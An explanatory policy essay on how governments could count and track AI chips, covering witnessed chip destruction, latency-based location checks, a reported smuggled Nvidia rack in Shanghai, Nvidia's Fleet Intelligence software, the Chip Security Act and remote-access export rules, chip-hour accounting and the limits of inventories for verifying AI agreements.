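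The safest rule for chips beyond repair is to destroy them in front of a witness. A provider that scraps 2,500 chips a year could keep them in a sealed store and have an inspector come once a quarter to read the identifiers of about 625 chips, watch them go through a shredder and sign a certificate. A dead chip cannot sign a random number to prove its identity, so the provider might present an empty package with a copied label. Inspectors should open a few packages at random to check. The registry should also keep the identifiers of destroyed chips, so that a false certificate can be detected if one of those chips later appears in a sales document or responds to a location check.

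### Locating a chip by signal delay

A running chip can provide evidence of its location between counts. A server at a known place, called a landmark, starts an attestation, the same signed exchange that inspectors can use on site, and measures the delay before the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

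A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and signing the reply takes time. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the estimate.

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from Shanghai to a landmark in Singapore takes at least 38 milliseconds. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might reply in 3 milliseconds, which would place it within 300 km of the landmark and rule out China. If the reply took 60 milliseconds, the limit would be 6,000 km, and the chip could be in Shanghai or on a slow connection in Johor. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away.

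Locating a chip near a border requires more precision. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply within 1.5 milliseconds to prove that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. A landmark farther south would allow more time.

The test cannot locate a chip that is switched off or in a warehouse. A silent chip may have failed, or somebody may have moved it to a cluster with no internet connection, where it can still train models. A regulator could require the holder to produce any chip that had been silent for, say, 30 days. Tampering is harder to deal with. If someone put a stolen key in another device near the landmark, replies would keep arriving on time after the real chip had left the country.

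### A sample rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a server system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying. Three days later, the system's Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had traced the serial numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the system had reached Shanghai.

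The evidence for the rack's location comes from Chinese financial documents in which Bloomberg found the serial numbers, as *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* explains. Bloomberg did not establish who had moved the rack. A borrower could in principle list equipment it does not have, but Gigabyte's records confirm that the company made and shipped a system with those numbers.

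Gigabyte had apparently followed the rules. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the company said it had obtained the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. But Malaysia had no specific law against re-exporting the chips. Its trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, which suggests his ministry had no complete list.

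Under an inventory account, the customer's book inventory would have listed 72 chips, and an inspector who asked to see them would have found them missing. Instead, the discovery took about a year and depended on journalists obtaining Chinese documents. The serial numbers led back to the last recorded buyer, but nobody had recorded the chips' route after that.

Gigabyte had shipped the rack as a sample unit. If each of its chips does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, the rack is equal to 180 H100s, or 11 times MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site. A regulator who left samples out of the account because there are so few of them could therefore miss a lot of computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that the rack's size and weight would make it hard to smuggle.

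There may be many more such machines. The Straits Times, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese central bank records list up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that linked companies used to raise money, much of it at the same data centre. At $45,000 per chip, $270 million would be about 6,000 chips, but the equipment may include other hardware, as well as chips that China can legally buy.

### What Fleet Intelligence records

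On the day of Gigabyte's press conference, Nvidia announced that *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the software can verify chips' location, authenticity and operating status, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. Earlier in November, Nvidia had made the software a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

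The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent reads the hardware's inventory details, temperature, power use and errors and sends them to an Nvidia-managed cloud service. The agent cannot change settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can check what it collects. On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the service also runs a cryptographic check, daily or on demand, to confirm that a chip is genuine and its firmware (built-in software) is unaltered. The service can monitor H100s and H200s but cannot check them in this way, which is a large gap because Nvidia has shipped millions of them.

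Reports differ on whether Nvidia can see all this information. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled chips. Yet the data goes to a service on Nvidia's own platform. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that customers use the platform to produce evidence for Bureau of Industry and Security audits and Nvidia's inspections, but that Nvidia does not receive an automatic feed for catching smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* similarly reports that Nvidia does not automatically get location data from every user. So Nvidia stores the information, but the customer seems to decide when to present it.

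It is also unclear how auditors will check a chip's location. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the software's accuracy to that of guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one building from another. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the November announcement gave neither a start date for the requirement nor the exact method of checking location.

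The software's records have some features of an inventory account. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which would make it hard for an operator to alter the report before showing it to an auditor. The notes also mention an optional setting that automatically removes machines that have been offline for a chosen period. The service records these removals, and the machines still appear in inventory reports. This is useful because a chip that goes offline should stay in its holder's account until somebody explains where it is.

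According to the release notes, an earlier version of the software mistakenly reported duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 chips. An inspector who trusted those numbers might have suspected forgery or counted two chips as one. Inspectors therefore need to check the software's data against the hardware from time to time.

A more basic weakness is that the operator decides which machines to enrol. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide tells operators to install the agent on each server and enter the "compute zone" it should be grouped under. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 chips, enrols 9,500 and sends the other 500 to China. The signed report would correctly list the 9,500 and give no sign that the others exist. To find the missing 500, someone would have to compare the number of chips enrolled with the number sold to that company. Nvidia could do this for its direct customers, but for chips sold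 through a server maker or reseller, it would need their records too.

The gap of about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, shows why the subtraction matters. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had studied all its deployments and "counted every one". That could be true despite the gap if Nvidia counted every chip in the buildings it knew about. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

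Coverage is still small. Nvidia says the software runs on more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and it has shipped millions more since. The new rule will raise the share, but it does not apply to American companies, other kinds of chip owner, or chips from other designers, such as Google's TPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or penalise customers who ignore it.

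### The hearings and the Chip Security Act

Huang answered questions from members of the House of Representatives behind closed doors on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel was due to do the same the next day. On 3 December, senators pressed Huang on Nvidia's compliance with export controls at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. Headlines that day in CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reported that he had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that in early October Nvidia had called the known diversion "insignificant" and a drop in the ocean compared with the computing power China already had.

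Shortly before the public hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the Act needed for inclusion. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December 2026 Congress had not voted on the final package. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made minimal changes to the Act and the two other chip bills in the package.

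Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed examples include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination.

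According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through inspections of their facilities, formal statements or location signals from the chips. Inspectors who took an inventory at every approved destination could compare a physical count with the export records, while a formal statement would add only the holder's word, which the Malaysian customer had already given Gigabyte. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, thinks the bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department.

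She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The bill does not forbid surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its own rules. Her other complaint is the deadline. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, companies might not have to comply until the end of 2027. At 2 million chips a quarter, factories would ship another 8 million by then. Under the wording Rehman quotes, a chip already abroad would seem to need a security mechanism only if its holder moved it again.

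The Act could therefore lead to regular counts of some exported chips, but it would not create a national stock account. Companies would not have to declare what they held when the Act took effect. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and Epoch AI estimates that they provide most of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The Act would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That might reveal a case like the one in Shanghai sooner, but only if the manufacturer had heard about it.

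### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

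Nvidia's own product is better evidence than a private conversation. A company that requires its customers to run location software can hardly claim that it's infeasible to tell which country a running chip is in. The association has a stronger case if "reliable verification" has to cover chips that are switched off or tampered with, since no signal can locate those. But the March text asks only for techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and it allows audits instead of signals. The Act could still work if location signals failed, but the Commerce Department would have to rely on audits, which are more expensive.

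Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company responded to proposals for remote kill switches in exported chips by arguing that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in. This is a good argument against remote shutdown but a weaker one against location checks. Infobae notes that the Act would reveal a chip's location without giving anyone the power to disable it. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, and outsiders can examine its agent's code.

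Some risk remains, because any program that sends data out of a server gives attackers one more thing to exploit. Nvidia's release notes list several security fixes to the agent and the service around it. Foreign governments may also distrust the software regardless of what it does. PC Gamer reports that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 to confirm that its H20 chips had no backdoors.

The security objection would become more serious under a proposal that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. The proposal would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If the licensing system failed or an attacker took it over, lawful users as well as smugglers could lose the use of their chips.

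The burden depends mainly on which method the Commerce Department chooses. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that location signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae. A chip that spent one second a day responding to a landmark would lose about 0.001% of its working time. Site audits cost far more because an auditor has to travel to the data centre and the operator has to escort them.

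Operators may care more about confidentiality than about cost. Fleet Intelligence is free, but it collects data on how heavily a company uses its chips, which a neocloud may not want its main supplier to store. A location check needs only an identifier, a signed reply and a time. The Commerce Department could require only these and leave the usage data optional.

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which suggests that tracking is worth at least a small burden. Nvidia's description of the diversion as a drop in the ocean implies that it is not. The estimate is very uncertain, but so is Nvidia's claim, because it counts only the diversion that authorities and journalists have already found.

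## What an accurate chip count cannot show

Even if records, inspections and location checks gave a regulator an exact count of every holder's AI chips and the location of each one, the regulator would not know what the chips were doing, who was using them, or how capable a model they could produce.

### Chips and chip-hours

A *chip-hour* is one chip available for one hour. A provider with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The provider could complete that run within the month, but its inventory would be the same if it spent the month running finished models for customers (*inference*) instead.

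Whether this matters depends on the rule. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a limit on how much computing power a company may own needs only a declaration of holdings and a search for hidden clusters. A rule about what companies may train or run needs much more. The paper breaks the task into four claims, and a count mainly helps with the last:

| Claim to verify | What a chip count contributes |
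|---|---|
| The declared work took place as described | Nothing |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Nothing |
| Declared data centres did no other large-scale work | The total number of chip-hours available |
| Nobody has a large undeclared cluster | The list against which inspectors search |

Accounting for chip-hours uses the same subtraction as accounting for chips:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − chip-hours of verified work − verified idle hours

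If the provider can explain 70 million of its 72 million chip-hours in a month, the other 2 million are enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost three years. But MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at 10²⁴ operations, and one month's unexplained chip-hours are enough for nearly three times that. To rule out a run of that size within the month, the provider would have to explain 99% of its chip-hours.

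*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a verifier could check what a data centre's chips are used for. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and the verifier repeats parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier subtracts the chip-hours for those jobs from the total and checks whether enough remain for a violation.

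Repeating the work exactly is difficult. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and GPUs do not always add in the same order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using whole-number arithmetic for inference, which avoids most of this problem. The data centre also has to keep its customers' inputs until the check. Storing them would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model, but some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their data.

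A provider could also exaggerate how many chip-hours an honest job took. If a job needed 8 million chip-hours and the provider reports 10 million, it can use the other 2 million secretly, and rerunning part of the job will still reproduce the reported results. To detect this, the verifier needs its own estimate of how efficiently the job should have run. The paper lists this as an open research problem.

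It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims:

| Layer | How it would check what chips do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Existing chips may be hackable |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
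| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total use, and verifiers repeat some of the work | Needs trusted computers and further research |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | A project may have few staff, or loyal ones |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other countries may be unable to check it |

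An inventory supports the search for undeclared clusters and gives the chip-hour account its total, but it is not a seventh layer. Both uses are necessary, because a cheat will choose whichever route has the weakest checks. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching secret work in a declared data centre, together they have an 87.5% chance. But if the search for hidden clusters has only a 20% chance of success, the cheat will build a hidden cluster, and better monitoring of declared sites will not improve the chance of catching it.

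The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. The three technical layers will probably be evadable until much more research is done, so two rival governments could not yet rely on a chip-hour account.

A domestic regulator has an easier task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud providers already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. A regulator could probably use these to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to see how much computing power a job used, but not to see what data a model learned from. These records would fill most of the gap left by a chip count if the provider is honest, but not if it is training the forbidden model itself.

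### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can use a large number of American chips without possessing any. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 GB200 systems and was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. An accurate inventory would list all of these chips in Indonesia.

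An inventory account can address Megaspeed's missing chips, but The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the company also supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers could therefore be using the chips that Nvidia did find, even if every chip is in the right building.

For years, the US government did not treat cloud computing as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that export rules do not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) narrowed this position in May 2025. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data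 centre would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will give companies from China or other restricted countries more computing power than the rule's threshold of about 758 H100s. The supplier no longer has to know of a military purpose. INF Tech's reported 2,304 chips, at about 40,000 TPP each, would be more than seven times that threshold.

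Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot simply avoid asking. The rule also covers remote access used to train models for these companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

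The threshold measures how much computing power customers can access, not how much they use. A data centre whose only Chinese customer rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, but that customer can use 6.1 million chip-hours, enough for nearly nine times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Renting 7,000 H100s for three days far exceeds the threshold but provides only about 500,000 chip-hours.

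A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It is less clear that the total counts if the ten operators are unrelated and the customer connects the chips itself. The firm advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up capacity.

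The Bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant this power. The House passed the Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in early December the Act was still pending and some lawmakers hoped to attach their chip bills to the annual defence bill. If the Act does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

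Nvidia has its own, much looser limit. It will not sell to buyers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A cloud company with 100,000 GPUs could therefore rent 50,000 to Chinese customers and still be eligible to buy from Nvidia, although the November rule would require a licence for far fewer.

The natural addition to an inventory account is a second list, showing which customer uses each large block of chips, for how many hours, and which company ultimately owns that customer. The November rule requires suppliers to collect some of this information by asking about a data centre's customers. National Law Review reports that suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This should expose open arrangements like INF Tech's. It will work less well against a Chinese company that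 hides behind a new firm in Singapore, since the data centre may unknowingly report the wrong owner.

### The same chips can do more each year

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the number of chips needed after t years is:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ gᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, work that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 3,300 next year, 1,100 the year after and 370 after three years. The regulator's count could stay exactly right throughout, even though the same number of chips could do 27 times as much work by the end.

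Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated the real rate in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The middle estimate is close to a tripling every year, but the range makes a large difference:

| Computing power needed halves every | Yearly gain | Chips needed after three years, starting from 10,000 | Time until 100 chips are enough |
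|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1,700 | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 440 | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 70 | 2.8 years |

The last column matters because MIRI expects hidden clusters to become quite difficult to find below 100 chips. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, a scheme that depends on finding the chips may have about three to eight years before the search becomes that hard. This assumes that the past trend continues and that small projects benefit as much as large ones, but some improvements may help only very large training runs.

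Regulators can respond by lowering their thresholds on a fixed schedule. On the middle estimate, a possession limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 440 after three years to keep the same model out of reach. This works for a while, but each cut applies the limit to more universities and small companies that have no interest in training a dangerous model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no agreement is likely to prevent a particular capability forever. It presents verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or restrict the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, though the paper calls this option costly. A limit on production would be relatively easy to add to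 an inventory account. Restrictions on experiments would also need the chip-hour account and would miss ideas that researchers can test on a few chips.

A chip count remains useful for comparing holders even after it stops being good evidence of who can train a dangerous model. If one company has 1,000,000 chips and another has 10,000, and both can use the same published algorithms, the first still has a hundred times the computing power, so the count is still good evidence of who can train the largest models.

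### Training at many sites, and on gaming cards

Thresholds for individual sites are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a model together. Companies usually prefer one big data centre, but a ban on large training runs would give cheats a reason to use many smaller ones.

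Splitting a training run between sites is difficult because the chips have to keep combining their results. Suppose two sites are training a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips work only 6% of the time. If they exchange results after every 100 steps, the chips work 86% of the time, although the model may learn a little less from each step.

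Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The model learned from about a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² operations. That is one-seventeenth of MIRI's 10²⁴ limit and less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. A small company did this openly two years ago, so a government working in secret could probably do much more now. Companies with fast private connections had gone further even before INTELLECT-1. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres.

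A complete national count is a good defence against this, because dividing 100,000 chips among 20 sites does not change the total. The problem arises when the rules exempt small sites or treat each site separately. The 25-gigabit test that MIRI's draft uses to group chips would miss the training in the example above, because exchanging 20 gigabytes every 100 steps takes less than 0.2 gigabits a second on average. Inspectors would need other evidence that the chips were working together.

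A much stricter limit on connections could help at declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Sending text requires little bandwidth. If each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the group would send out only about four megabits a second. A limit of ten megabits a second would let the group keep serving customers, but a single 20-gigabyte exchange with another group would take more than four hours. This would make joint training impractical without giving inspectors access to anyone's code. However, images and video need faster connections, and the limit would not affect chips at undeclared sites.

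Gaming cards are harder to count. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, has a total processing performance of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. By that measure, 24,000 of them equal the 8,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. Gamers own many such cards, and few governments would want to register them all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its scope to thousands of high-end chips, partly because covering smaller amounts of computing could intrude on consumer hardware.

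Gaming cards would be a poor substitute for H100s. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and slower links to other cards. It also draws up to 450 watts, so 24,000 of them would need 10.8 megawatts before cooling, almost twice as much as 8,000 H100s. A regulator could leave private owners alone and require sellers to report bulk orders, such as anything above 100 cards. That would catch a company that bought new cards in bulk, but not one that collected them second-hand.

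Other chips can fall just outside the legal definition. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists older chips and local manufacture as ways to avoid customs monitoring. A definition based on several measures of performance, including memory, would cover more of these chips, but designers would still have a reason to make chips just below each limit.

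### A sensitive list, and countries that refuse to join

An attacker with a full registry would know where a country's AI chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility that an adversary could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets. The paper considers these declarations less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain a company's models and algorithms. A stolen model would be more immediately valuable to a rival than a list of chip locations.

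Other governments would learn little from the registry about the largest data centres, because satellite images already show the buildings and their power supplies. They would learn more about small sites, exact numbers of chips and recent deliveries. This information is useful to thieves and competitors as well as armies. A single database would also give the government that ran it a detailed view of its own technology industry.

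Splitting up the information would reduce the damage from a leak. Each country could keep its own full list, give the international body national totals and a cryptographic summary that prevents later changes, and show inspectors only the entries for the site they are visiting. These measures protect the details well, but inspectors still need to know where the declared sites are, which would not satisfy a government that considers the locations secret.

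A country that makes its own chips can refuse to take part. China is the most important case, and its output is uncertain. Tang and Tran cite an estimate implying that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 0.8 times the TPP of an H100, so this would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei may not have met its plan, and some of its chips may contain dies made by TSMC.

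If Huawei did make that many, they would be less than 2% of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's growth rate implies for worldwide sales in 2026, but 60 times the 8,000 needed for a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations. A count that excluded them could therefore estimate the world's computing power well and still be useless for verifying a ban on large training runs.

The US government may soon have to publish yearly assessments of China's AI chips, factories, data centres and computing capacity. The China AI Power Report Act, which two senators introduced in August, would require them for three years, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The reports would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. They would provide useful estimates, but these would not be based on a count of the chips.

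Persuading China to join would fix far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative countries, and offering or withholding a share in the benefits of AI. Control over access to American chips gives the United States some leverage now, but it will lose much of that leverage if China can make enough good chips itself. China would also want something in return, probably including an equally thorough count of American chips.

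### Is nuclear accounting the wrong model?

Krawec reports that critics have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable, citing differences in technology, enforcement and the role of governments. She examines which of 24 IAEA verification tools could work for AI, without arguing for or against such an agency.

The critics are right that AI chips differ from plutonium in some important ways. A thief usually has to remove plutonium from a civilian plant to make a bomb, which leaves a gap in the account, but someone can misuse an AI chip without moving it. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little over the decades, while the number of chips needed for a given model falls every year. Once a training run is finished, its owner can also copy the model to other computers, so seizing the chips may come too late.

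Borrowing individual methods avoids some of these objections, because the balance equation, random sampling, seals and matching shipments with receipts do not depend on any special property of uranium or plutonium.

Krawec gives her highest rating to a tool that needs no inspectors, the IAEA's database of public material. The database collects news, trade announcements, scientific articles and other sources twice a day, tags each item by country and facility, and passes it to analysts to confirm or reject. Researchers could build a similar public database for AI, including shipments of computing hardware, without permission from any government or company. It would help them notice an undeclared data centre, but it would not give them a verified count of the chip stock.

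The hardware inventory is harder to adopt, which weakens the argument that AI regulators can use the IAEA's methods without a similar institution. A research group can copy the database, and companies can volunteer extra information, but an inventory is reliable only if somebody can require every holder to submit it and can send inspectors to check. The US Commerce Department could do part of this for exported chips through licence conditions. To get a count they both trust, the United States and China would have to create a body with some of the IAEA's powers or give each other the right to inspect.
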